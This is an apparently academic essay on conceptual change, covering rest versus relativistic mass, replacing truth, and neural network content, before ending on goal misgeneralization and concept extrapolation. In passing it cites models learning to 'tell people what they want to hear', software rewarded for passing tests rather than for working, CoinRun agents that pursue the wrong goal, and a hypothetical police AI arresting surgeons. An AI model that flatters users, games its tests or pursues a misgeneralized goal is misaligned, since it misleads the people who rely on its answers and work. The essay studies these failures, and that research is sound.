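When Newton introduced mass in 1687, he defined it as the amount of matter in a body. In his mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer, however fast they move relative to it. After Einstein, no single quantity could have both properties. Okun, in *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year*, gives the formula for momentum that Max Planck wrote down in 1906:

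momentum = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the body's mass at rest, v is its velocity and c is the speed of light. If a body has a rest mass of 1 kg and moves at 0.6 times the speed of light, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The momentum is then 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, in units of kilograms times the speed of light.

To keep momentum equal to mass times velocity, a physicist has to say that this body has a mass of 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 1.25 kg. This is its relativistic mass, and it depends on the observer, since someone travelling alongside the body would find 1 kg. A physicist who wants mass to be the same for everyone will say that the mass is still 1 kg, and that momentum was never exactly mass times velocity.

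At everyday speeds the choice makes no practical difference. On an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the relativistic mass of a 1 kg bag exceeds its rest mass by less than a billionth of a gram.

Mass also had other roles, such as adding up when bodies combine. Suppose two of these 1 kg bodies fly at each other, each at 0.6 of the speed of light, and stick together. The lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kg, which equals the sum of their relativistic masses (1.25 kg each) but exceeds the sum of their rest masses (2 kg). Okun's example is an electron and a positron that turn into two photons. Neither photon has rest mass, but the pair has the rest mass of two electrons.

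Newton's rule that force equals mass times acceleration is harder to preserve, because the moving body responds to a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kg, but to a push from behind as if its mass were about 1.95 kg.

| Role in Newton's mechanics | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | No | Yes |
| Every observer finds the same mass | Yes | No |
| The mass of a whole is the sum of its parts' masses | No | Yes |
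| The mass of an isolated system stays constant | Yes | Yes |
| Force is mass times acceleration | No | Only for sideways forces |

### What "mass" meant before the split

Newton's followers believed that momentum is mass times velocity and that mass is the same for every observer. The first belief is true only if "mass" refers to relativistic mass, and the second only if it refers to rest mass. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that nothing determines which quantity they were referring to. He concluded that the word was "partially referring" to both, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase.

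On Field's view, also known as partial denotation, most of what Newtonians said can be true. "A cannonball has more mass than a musket ball" is true because it holds for both quantities. "Momentum is exactly mass times velocity" holds for only one, so it is neither true nor false. The test for "signature" worked the same way, with several functions instead of two quantities.

*Meaning spaces* quotes Thomas Kuhn, who held instead that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass refer to different things, partly because Newtonian mass is conserved while Einstein's can turn into energy. That contrast doesn't hold for the rest mass of an isolated system, which Okun says is conserved. Kuhn could still have pointed out that, in Einstein's theory, a system's rest mass is not generally the sum of the rest masses of its parts. But if "mass" referred to neither modern quantity before Einstein, it is hard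 to see how the remark about the cannonball could have been true.

Field's conclusion may not apply to many other words. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientists' definitions are imprecise but that this doesn't normally make it indeterminate what their terms refer to. "Mass" could still be an exception, because both candidates are real and each fits a central belief.

Sainsbury and Tye are originalists, who hold that a concept's origin determines its identity. They say that two concepts can't have the same origin, so neither successor can be the concept that Newton introduced. On their view there are three concepts, and the two later ones began when physicists first distinguished them. Sainsbury and Tye treat fusion similarly. Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently thought of the particles now known as quarks, which Zweig called aces, and the present concept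 began when physicists merged the two men's concepts. On this account, physicists couldn't choose which kind of mass to call "mass" by identifying one of them as the old concept, so they had to choose on other grounds.

### Why physicists mostly chose rest mass

At first many physicists chose relativistic mass. In *On the abuse and use of relativistic mass*, Oas traces this to a wish to keep Newton's formula for momentum, and quotes Richard Tolman's 1912 view that relativistic mass was "best suited" to be the mass of a moving body. Einstein later advised against it in a letter. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov disputes the usual translation of part of that letter, but even in Petkov's version Einstein prefers to speak only of rest mass. *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity*, a 2020 review of teaching, describes rest mass as the accepted notion.

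Function explains much of why rest mass kept the name "mass". Every electron has the same rest mass, so a physicist can use it to identify an electron at any speed. Relativistic mass is a body's energy divided by c², and physicists already had the word "energy". They can add up energies instead of relativistic masses, and they can calculate momentum from energy and velocity. If "mass" had gone to relativistic mass, physicists would have had two words for nearly the same thing and no short word for the quantity that all observers agree on. So whether a role would otherwise have lacked a short word mattered more than how important it had been to Newton.

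But this reason was available for decades before most textbooks acted on it. In *Relativistic mass and modern physics*, Silagadze (2011) repeats Okun's remark that Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz published the first textbook to treat mass as independent of velocity, in 1940. Oas examined 637 works and found that 477 still relied on relativistic mass. Introductory textbooks began to drop it in the 1990s, after several physicists had campaigned against it in journals, while popular books went on using it. One well-known textbook dropped it and later brought it back, which Oas attributes to a new contributor who favoured it. Function gave physicists a good reason to change, but people still had to argue for it, and some were never persuaded. Wolfgang Rindler, for example, defended relativistic mass because it gave him a feeling for how large momentum is at various speeds.

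Critics also say that relativistic mass confuses people. Oas had 164 students read a short popular passage about it and then imagine twins, Al on a fast train and Bob on the ground. Bob's scale reads 200 pounds, and the students had to say what each twin would see on Al's scale. Fewer than a fifth gave the right answer, which is 200 pounds for both. The most common answer was that Bob would see a higher number than Al, although both would be looking at the same needle. This is weak evidence against the concept because no group read a passage that explained relativity without relativistic mass.

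### Serving the old functions elsewhere

The history of mass fits a proposal by Nado (2019), in *Conceptual engineering, truth, and efficacy*. Prinzing required a revised concept to keep all the functions of the old one. Nado thinks this requirement is too strict for a single concept, and would let conceptual engineers split concepts, merge them or change the subject, as long as something in the new scheme serves each function that people still need. Physicists can no longer find a system's exact mass by adding up the masses of its parts, but they haven't lost anything, because they can add up energies.

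Sometimes a concept has no recognisable successor. Many biologists now classify animals by common ancestry, and the smallest such group that contains every fish also contains humans. Few people would call that group "fish". On Nado's view, this doesn't count against the new classification if its other groups do what biologists needed "fish" for.

The proposal still rules out some replacements. A philosopher could "solve" the problem of free will by defining free will as the property of being a water molecule. The new concept would be perfectly clear, but nothing would serve the old concept's function. Nado also changes what a critic has to show. A critic who finds a case that the old concept covered and the new one doesn't must also say what purpose was served by covering it.

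Nado deliberately gives no general theory of function and counts any regular use of a concept as one, so people have to judge which uses they still need. Splitting a concept can also cause a problem, because the concept may be useful precisely because it combines several functions. For example, a single moment of death lets a hospital, a bank and a family agree on a date. If each function goes to a different concept, that agreement is lost, even though each of those functions is still served. Nado could reply that agreement is another function to preserve, but then some concepts shouldn't be split.

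### Two concepts of truth

Kevin Scharp took mass as his model when he proposed to replace the concept of truth. People ordinarily accept two rules about truth:

- If snow is white, then "snow is white" is true.
- If "snow is white" is true, then snow is white.

These rules lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it were true, what it says would hold, so it would not be true. So it is not true. But that is what it says, so it is true.

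Scharp gives each rule to a different concept. Ascending truth has only the rule that if snow is white, then "Snow is white" is true, and descending truth has only the converse. Consider the sentence "This sentence is not descending-true." The same reasoning shows that it is not descending-true, which is what it says. It is therefore ascending-true, and no contradiction follows. Sentences about snow are either both ascending-true and descending-true or neither, just as the two kinds of mass nearly coincide at everyday speeds.

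Neither replacement can do everything "true" does, even in a simple conversation. Suppose a detective checks each of a witness's statements and tells a colleague, "Everything she said is true." The colleague remembers that the witness said the car was red, and concludes that it was. The detective's checks support calling the statements ascending-true, but the colleague's conclusion requires them to be descending-true. They can ignore the difference because nothing the witness said was paradoxical.

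Scharp (2010), in *Replacing Truth*, accordingly doesn't ask people to stop using the word "true". He repeats in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth* (2018) that the replacements are needed only where the difference between them isn't negligible, mainly in theories of meaning. The word therefore stays with the old, defective concept instead of passing to either successor. Queloz thinks the two new concepts could well have authority for theorists who care above all about consistency. Asay, in *Irreplaceable Truth*, argues that the replacements can't do the theoretical work that Scharp designed them for. If Asay is right, truth differs from mass in an important way, because physicists already had two quantities that worked when they argued about the word "mass".

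### Rules for inheriting a word

There are at least four ways to choose which successor keeps the old word. The word could go to the successor that serves the most important function, or to the one that serves the most functions. It could go to the one that keeps most past uses true, which is close to Carnap's requirement that a new concept be usable in most cases where people used the old one. Or it could go to the one that would cause the least confusion.

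These rules can disagree. Nado mentions the league, a unit that was originally the distance a person could walk in an hour. People in a mountain valley might still use it that way. On flat ground their league is about five kilometres, but on the steep path to the pass it is only two, so they say that the pass, ten kilometres away, is five leagues away. A surveyor then distinguishes a fixed length of five kilometres from an hour's walk. Which of the two should be called a league?

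For people who could be caught on the path after dark, the league's most important function is to show when they will arrive, which favours the hour's walk. The fixed length serves more functions, since surveyors can use it to draw maps, compare fields and price a road. The hour's walk keeps more past statements true, including what everyone has said about the pass. But if maps from the plains already use "league" for five kilometres, the fixed length would confuse travellers less.

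| Rule | Who gets "mass" | Who gets "league" |
|---|---|---|
| Most important function | Depends on the physicist's work | The hour's walk |
| Most functions | Relativistic mass | The fixed length |
| Most past uses kept true | No practical difference | The hour's walk |
| Least confusion | Probably rest mass | The fixed length |

Counting functions seems the worst of these rules, because the result depends on how one divides them. Relativistic mass fully keeps three of the five roles in the earlier table and rest mass keeps two, but they would tie if "all electrons have the same mass" counted as a separate role. Avoiding confusion seems the best rule for a *word*, since a concept can serve any function under another name, but people need to know what others are talking about. This rule can give different answers for different audiences, though, as it would for the valley's residents and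 its visitors.

People can also let one word keep several meanings. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, describe work by Philipp Haueis on scientific concepts that are patchworks of uses, each suited to its own field. Having several meanings causes little trouble until someone applies a result from one field in another.

### The word and the decision

Whichever successor keeps the word, people still need the concept that suits the decision they are making. An engineer who designs magnets to steer fast particles has to allow for their momentum. At 0.6 of the speed of light, multiplying rest mass by velocity understates the momentum by a fifth, so the magnets would be a fifth too weak. The engineer has to multiply the rest mass by 1.25 first, whether or not anyone calls the result a mass. A rescue team in the valley that is deciding when to start looking for a missing walker needs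 to know how many hours the walk takes, even if "league" now means five kilometres. Queloz, following Bernard Williams, argues that redefining a word doesn't change the concerns people already had.

The choice of word can still change decisions by accident, because existing rules contain it. Suppose an old law in the valley requires innkeepers to take in anyone who has come more than four leagues. A traveller who has climbed for five hours to the inn at the pass qualifies under the old use. But the climb is only ten kilometres, or two of the surveyor's leagues, so an innkeeper who reads the law in the new sense will turn the traveller away. The law was presumably meant for tired people, and a judge could still apply it to hours of walking even though "league" now means a length. Laws that mention death or mothers can cause the same problem. The valley could avoid it by changing "four leagues"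 to "four hours' walk" in the law when it adopts the surveyor's meaning.

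## What training fixes about the meaning of neural network representations

Unlike the phrase "four leagues", which lawmakers can explain, the states inside a neural network have no author who could say what they mean. But engineers can record everything that happens during training. Nobody will ever have such a record for frogs or signatures, so networks are a good test of the view that a history of selection determines what a representation is about.

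### Training as selection

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations depend on the input.

A large language model is a network that predicts text. It starts with random weights, which produce gibberish. In the first stage, called pre-training, an algorithm gives it part of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The algorithm then measures the error, or loss:

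loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose the passage is "The capital of Poland is" and the network gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.1, so the loss is about 2.30. The algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. When the probability reaches 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. The algorithm repeats this process over an enormous amount of text.

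This fits Wright's formula for functions quite well, since the weights have their present values partly because those values lowered the loss. An activation pattern that has never occurred before can also have a function, just as a hoverfly's turn can have a purpose even if no earlier fly made exactly that turn.

Training differs from natural selection in that it usually alters one network instead of choosing among many competitors. But etiological theorists already allow learning to create functions. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows Nicholas Shea in counting learning from feedback, alongside evolution, as a process that can determine what counts as success. Some activations are probably by-products with no function, like the thumping of the heart. A network whose weights came together by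 chance would have no functions, just like Swampman.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, show why one might look to training for meaning. They imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The bank can show her every calculation, but with different training data the same program could have rated people's political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who hold that content depends partly on things outside the system, but they think existing externalist theories are too tailored to humans. They adapt Kripke's theory of reference to explain how SmartCredit's causal history could give its output the content "high risk". To explain what makes the output apply this content to Lucie, they propose a separate theory based on function.

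The programmers trained SmartCredit to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. This is a problem for the example because that training seems to fit "this person is a bad risk" and "an assessor would call this person a bad risk" equally well, and the two meanings differ wherever the assessors were prejudiced.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to have representations. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose meaning. But teleosemantics holds that a state represents something only if another part of the system uses it in the right way, and Wu thinks a system with such a part already represents things. If Wu is right, the theory explains which content a representation has, but not how anything became a representation.

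A defender can reply by describing the use in purely causal terms. In a network with random weights, later layers already respond to the numbers they get from earlier layers, but training hasn't yet selected any of these responses. During training, the signals and responses change together because the combination lowers the loss, and so they acquire functions. No step in this description requires a state that already has content. Wu could answer that the result may be only a "statistical encoding", a compressed record of regularities in the data, and that real representation requires later processing to be sensitive to what a state is about. That requirement is reasonable, but whether it is met depends on the particular network, and it doesn't make the explanation circular.

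### Predicting text and tracking the world

A language model learns from regularities in text, which suggests that its states could only be about text. Williams retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the speakers. Its replies may look sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

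In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models can connect their internal states to the world better than the octopus seems to. They take two conditions from theories of mental representation: an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information.

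The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so patterns in their text carry information about it. This connection to the world is indirect, but most people's connection to enriched uranium is indirect too.

The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would plausibly learn to predict that language very well, although its states would have nothing to track. Williams adds that pre-training wouldn't correct a false answer if that answer was the most likely continuation. The weights change according to how probable a word is, and truth matters only to the extent that people tend to write true things.

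Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a network can become good at prediction by tracking what the text is about. People can describe a single situation in a huge number of ways. Memorising each description would take far more capacity than tracking the situation and working out from it what someone might say. Since a network's capacity is limited, training should favour tracking the situation where that is possible. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this happens only in limited domains, and they still call this part of their case tentative in a later post about the paper.

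The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Williams agrees that a model trained only to predict text might represent real geography as a means of predicting. For example, if the text so far suggests a writer who is bad at geography, the model might start from the actual capital and adjust away from the truth. The hoverfly's formula for turning is likewise a means of catching females. So the whole network's function of predicting text doesn't settle what functions its parts have. Grindrod's artificial language shows only that prediction doesn't always select for tracking a world. It may still do so when the text is about one.

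### What later training adds

After pre-training, developers usually train a language model further on people's judgments of its answers. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that the second network scores its answers higher. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if the raters prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states because they carry information about the world. Those states then have a function that depends on the world outside the text.

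Williams agrees, and uses an example to separate the two stages. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news travels slowly and most people still write that it is Warsaw. A model that hasn't been retrained will also answer "Warsaw". It has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but if later training gave it the task of answering correctly, it is mistaken, just as a person who hadn't heard the news would be.

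Grindrod objects that it would be odd if later training, a "relatively marginal procedure", made the difference between having content and having none, since models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having content. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any such states. They also note that later training has become more central to what models can do, so "marginal" fits less well than it did.

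A better version of the objection concerns states that later training leaves alone. Suppose pre-training produced a state that tracks which cities are capitals, and later training hardly changed the weights behind it. Those weights may have survived because they helped the model answer accurately, or just because nothing in the later training favored changing them, which wouldn't count as selection. To tell which, one would have to find out whether disturbing the weights during later training would have lowered the reward enough for the algorithm to restore them.

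Raters are another difficulty because they reward what they *believe* is accurate. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, admit that models learn to predict text and then, in effect, "to tell people what they want to hear". Where raters share a false belief, training favours the false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters usually approve of an answer because it is true, so truth still explains much of what training kept. That seems right, but the raters' approval explains it too, just as the light reflected from a fly, along with the fly itself, helps to explain why frogs got fed.

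Developers can avoid relying on opinion by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. This ties success more directly to correctness, but only for what the check covers. If software is rewarded for passing a set of tests, "software that works" and "software that passes the tests" fit the training equally well until the tests miss a fault.

Giving a network a camera or a body doesn't automatically solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a network that learned to match photographs with captions. Its inputs include pictures of dogs, but its training rewarded only correct matches, so they think there is less reason to say its states are about dogs than there is for a text-only model trained for accuracy. Connecting a trained language model to a robot gives the model's states no new functions unless the robot's successes and failures then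 change the model's weights.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Grindrod thinks philosophers should ask about words, not internal states. English speakers already use "Warsaw" for a particular city, and a model that takes part in an existing language can use the word meaningfully even if its activations represent nothing. This is plausible for the sentences a model produces, but it doesn't explain what an activation in the middle of the network stands for, which Lucie wanted to know when she pointed at one neuron and asked what its number meant.

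### What probes and interventions can show

Researchers can look for an answer to Lucie's question inside a network. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how different fields use the word "representation" and distinguish three levels:

- A state carries information about something, as a person's heart rate carries information about how excited they are.
- The information is useful for the system's goals or in a format that the system could easily use. Signals leaving the eye contain information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further to make that explicit.
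- The system actually uses the information.

Researchers often start with a probe, a small separate program that learns to guess some feature from a network's activations alone. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and turn over their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

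This alone shows only that the activations contain the information. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from them. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network encoded squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board. So the network was using the information, which it encoded in different categories from the ones the first researchers had probed for.

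The intervention doesn't show whether the state is about a *board*. The rules determine the position from the list of moves, so "this square is mine" and "the moves so far imply that this square is mine" are always true or false together. A program also generated many of the training games by picking legal moves at random, so those games were never played on a physical board. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the state to be about the game, something outside language. That is reasonable if a game consists of its moves and positions, but then Othello is a weak guide to whether a state could be about Warsaw.

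Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that activations in ordinary language models are arranged partly by the location and date of the places and events in the text, so that an event's activation falls between those of earlier and later ones. On theories like Shea's, this kind of structural correspondence can give content to a state. Williams warns that correspondences are easy to find. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, their shades would correspond to something, but they wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the shade of a neuron. A correspondence can give content to a state only if the system relies on it and succeeds because of it.

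Jack Merullo and colleagues offer some evidence that models rely on relations between activations. They isolated the change that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" partway through a model and applied it to other countries. This often made the right capital more likely, and sometimes made the model name that capital, as when "China" became "Beijing". It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

In a study by Yida Chen and colleagues, pushing a city's activation away from its true coordinates made models worse at naming its country. Williams sees two gaps in this result. A model's training determines how to measure its performance, and these models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not how often they were right. The researchers also didn't test the rival explanation that the models rely on which words occur together. Williams proposes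 testing both explanations on cases where word patterns differ from the facts. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. One could adjust a model's activations to match the real map of countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the word patterns more closely. The change that improved performance more would show what the model was relying on.

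Other research compares networks with one another. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, their representations converge because they all approximate one underlying reality. Their evidence was that larger models are more alike in which inputs they treat as similar. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that this can't show what the models represent. If a horse in bad light sets off the same state as a dog, two models that share the state will match in how they respond to both animals, whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that models' activations can be arranged alike even when the models are sensitive to different properties. Landau and Keren also report work by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the similarity expected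 by chance grows with model size. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They list five conditions philosophers have placed on representation, including carrying information, affecting behaviour and arising from selection, and argue that language models meet all five. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because that requires stable dispositions to act, and the evidence for such dispositions is inconclusive. They make a strong case that models represent something, but it is much less clear what the models' states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that some contents are "alien" and match no human concept.

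### A coin at the end of the level

Training can leave a network's goal undetermined. The video game CoinRun is a simple example that avoids the complication of word meanings. A network controls a figure that starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Training rewards the network for touching the coin, which is always at the far right in the standard levels.

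In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. They report that the agents still ran and jumped competently, but often ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. If an agent had finished a thousand training levels, both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" would have accounted for all thousand rewards.

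Millikan would ask whether getting the coin or going right explains the rewards. The game gives a reward when the figure touches the coin, wherever the coin is. If a training level had had no coin, running to the end would have earned nothing. This suggests that the behaviour was for getting coins and that going right was only a means. If so, an agent that runs past the coin has failed to do what its behaviour was for, as a hoverfly does when it chases a pebble.

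However, going right also helps to explain the rewards, since that is how the agent reached every coin. Neander's theory, on which content depends on what a detector responds to, could give a different answer. If nothing in the network responds to the coin as such, the network can't be representing it, and an agent that runs to the end has done what its internal states direct it to do. This is the same disagreement as the one about the frog, except that here the complete history is available. That doesn't settle it, because the dispute is about which part of the history determines content.

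The agent may also represent no goal at all, and have only learned habits such as pressing "right" and jumping at obstacles, which would earn the same rewards. Looking inside the network can help distinguish these possibilities. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a similar agent, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the mouse by editing them. But they concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on the context, so a theory that requires a choice between "cheese" and "corner" would misdescribe this mouse.

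Engineers can make the history more informative by moving the coin in some of the training levels, and Langosco and colleagues found that this made the failure less common. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that when such levels are rare, an agent can come close to the highest possible average reward while pursuing the wrong goal, because the rare levels hardly affect the average. In small grid worlds, agents did better with training methods that seek out the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned, though these methods didn't always succeed.

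Such training rules out "go right", but if nothing else in the game is round and yellow, the agent's history still fits "get the coin" and "touch the round yellow thing" equally well. Engineers can only design training to distinguish between goals they have thought of. On Millikan's theory, running past the coin would count as a mistake, but that is little help to someone about to use the agent in a new place. They need to know what the agent will do, or to have an agent that can recognise that two goals fit its training and ask which one they meant.

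## Extending 'human' and 'harm' by purpose

An agent that runs past the coin only loses a game. Mistakes about "human" and "harm" can have much worse consequences, because so many laws and moral rules use these words. Both concepts have several functions, which can support different answers in unfamiliar cases.

### Three jobs for "human"

People use "human" to name a species, to mark who has protections such as a right to life, and to mark who has responsibilities. A biologist classifying a jawbone needs only the first use. Even in familiar cases, someone can have full protection without responsibilities, as a newborn baby does.

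The word "human" both names a species and marks who has protection. These two uses have applied to different beings less often than they might have, because no closely similar species is alive. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is so clear. Some of the biggest fights are about embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. He asks what would happen if there were still large numbers of Neanderthals.

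Biologists disagree about whether Neanderthals were a separate species, so the first job leaves their status uncertain. The second gives a strong reason to include them, since a Neanderthal could presumably suffer and would have plans that death would cut short. The third depends on which rules they could understand, and they might understand laws against theft but not the tax code. The earlier test for settled cases leaves open whether Neanderthals are "human", but lawmakers could protect them without settling that question. Armstrong adds that Neanderthals might not value some of the things people value, so they might need a different list of rights.

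### A sharper concept of a person

Philosophers often use "person" instead of "human" for whoever has the protections. In 1972 Michael Tooley defined a person as anything with a serious right to life. He argued that having a right to something depends on being able to want it, and that a being can't want to go on existing unless it has some idea of itself as lasting through time. A Neanderthal adult would probably meet this condition, but a newborn baby wouldn't, and Tooley accepted that killing a newborn could be permissible.

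Bernard Williams objected in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that "person" looks like the name of a kind of creature, although most of the features it depends on, such as self-consciousness and responsibility, come in degrees. The degree required for one purpose may be wrong for another. A two-year-old is too young to stand trial, but that is no reason to doubt the child is a person.

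Queloz doesn't think precision is reason enough to adopt Tooley's concept. He borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, in which someone asks for a bread knife and gets a razor blade because it is sharper.

This is a good reply to anyone who recommends a concept for its precision, but Tooley also had an argument about what rights require. People who find his conclusion revolting still have to say which step of the argument is wrong. One answer is that people want a protection nobody has to qualify for, since whoever sets the qualification could use it to exclude people they dislike. A concept with this function needs a boundary that is easy to check and hard to manipulate. Being born to human parents meets both requirements and protects babies, but it might leave out Neanderthals, who would need the protection just as much.

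### Who harmed Tom?

The concept of harm also serves several purposes. *Some Acts Really Harm* cites the doctors' rule "First, do no harm", the saying "No harm, no foul", and John Stuart Mill's principle that a society may use power over its members against their will only to prevent harm to others. Harm can give people a special reason not to act, be a ground for compensation, or trigger blame.

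Philosophers have proposed several definitions, including these:

- **Counterfactual:** an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.
- **Causal:** an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state.
- **Worse than nothing:** a person harms someone by leaving them worse off than if the person had done nothing to them.

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, considers the first attractive. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* notes that supporters of the second disagree about whether a bad state is one that is bad in itself, worse than the person's earlier state, or worse than the state they would otherwise be in. *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* defends the third.

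Most injuries are harms on all three definitions. The definitions can give different results in cases of pre-emption, where one cause produces an injury before another can. Suppose Vera trips Tom on a staircase and he breaks his wrist. If she hadn't, Max would have tripped him on the next step, with the same result. On the counterfactual definition, Vera didn't harm Tom, because he would have been no better off if she hadn't tripped him. Max didn't harm Tom either, because Max never touched him. On the causal definition, Vera harmed Tom because she caused the break.

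Which definition works better depends on the job:

- **A special reason against acting.** If the reason is supposed to come from the difference an act makes to someone, the counterfactual definition fits, since Tom's wrist will break whatever Vera does. She still has other reasons not to trip him.
- **A ground for compensation.** The causal definition seems better, because it gives Tom someone to ask for his medical costs. On the counterfactual definition nobody harmed him, so he would have to pay them himself.
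- **A trigger for blame.** Neither definition fits well. Max was about to do exactly what Vera did and was only too slow, but he harmed nobody on either definition.

The purposes a concept serves need to be described in more detail. If compensation is meant to put Tom where he would have been without Vera's act, she owes him nothing. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* mentions McCarthy's view that people can owe compensation for exposing someone to a risk even if they do no harm, so we may not need the concept of harm to decide when compensation is owed.

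According to *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), many philosophers regard pre-emption as the most important challenge to the counterfactual definition, and Immerman argues that the third definition avoids it. The third definition does avoid it if Vera herself would otherwise have tripped Tom on the next step, because Tom would have been fine if she had done nothing to him. It less clearly helps when Max is waiting, since Tom would have broken his wrist even if Vera had left him alone. Immerman leaves open exactly how to understand "if A had done nothing to B".

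### Bradley's case against the concept

Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that philosophers should stop using the concept of harm in moral theory because no single notion meets all their requirements. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, lists some of the requirements Bradley gives. A definition must fit the clear cases, apply to different kinds of beings, give a unified account of harm, and not presuppose that harming is wrong. Bradley thought the counterfactual definition was the best available but failed on pre-emption and omissions. In his example of an omission, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him.

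De Villiers-Botha agrees that the counterfactual definition still has both problems, but doesn't necessarily agree that philosophers should abandon the concept of harm. Failed definitions are fairly weak evidence against a concept, since people went on using the concept of knowledge while philosophers' definitions of it kept failing. If Vera trips Tom and nobody else is waiting, she harms him on every definition, and calling it harm does all three jobs. A doctor can follow "First, do no harm" in cases like that without a theory of pre-emption. A legislator who foresees pre-emption can write "causes an injury" in the law on compensation. Bradley's argument is more worrying for a principle like Mill's, where the exact boundary of harm determines what a state may forbid.

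Alastair Norcross defends another option in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025). On his contextualist view, whether an act counts as harming someone depends on which alternative people are comparing it with. People can truly say that Vera harmed Tom if they compare her act with a safe walk downstairs, and truly deny it if they compare her act with what Max would have done. Ben Eggleston objected that people could then say an act wasn't a harming even though they had truthfully called it one yesterday. Norcross replies that a radical proposal is bound to look unfamiliar. His view allows "harm" to serve different purposes in different conversations, but people still have to decide which comparison matters for their purpose.

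### Armstrong's talking teddy bears

When people meet a strange case, they can stop and reconsider what their words are for, but a machine with a goal that depends on "human" or "harm" may simply act on whatever extension it has learned. Armstrong and Gorman call it "model splintering" when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in another, and they call extending a concept to the new model "concept extrapolation".

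*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains that human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of features that usually occur together. It describes a hypothetical police AI that arrests transplant surgeons because it has learned that death is the stopping of a heart.

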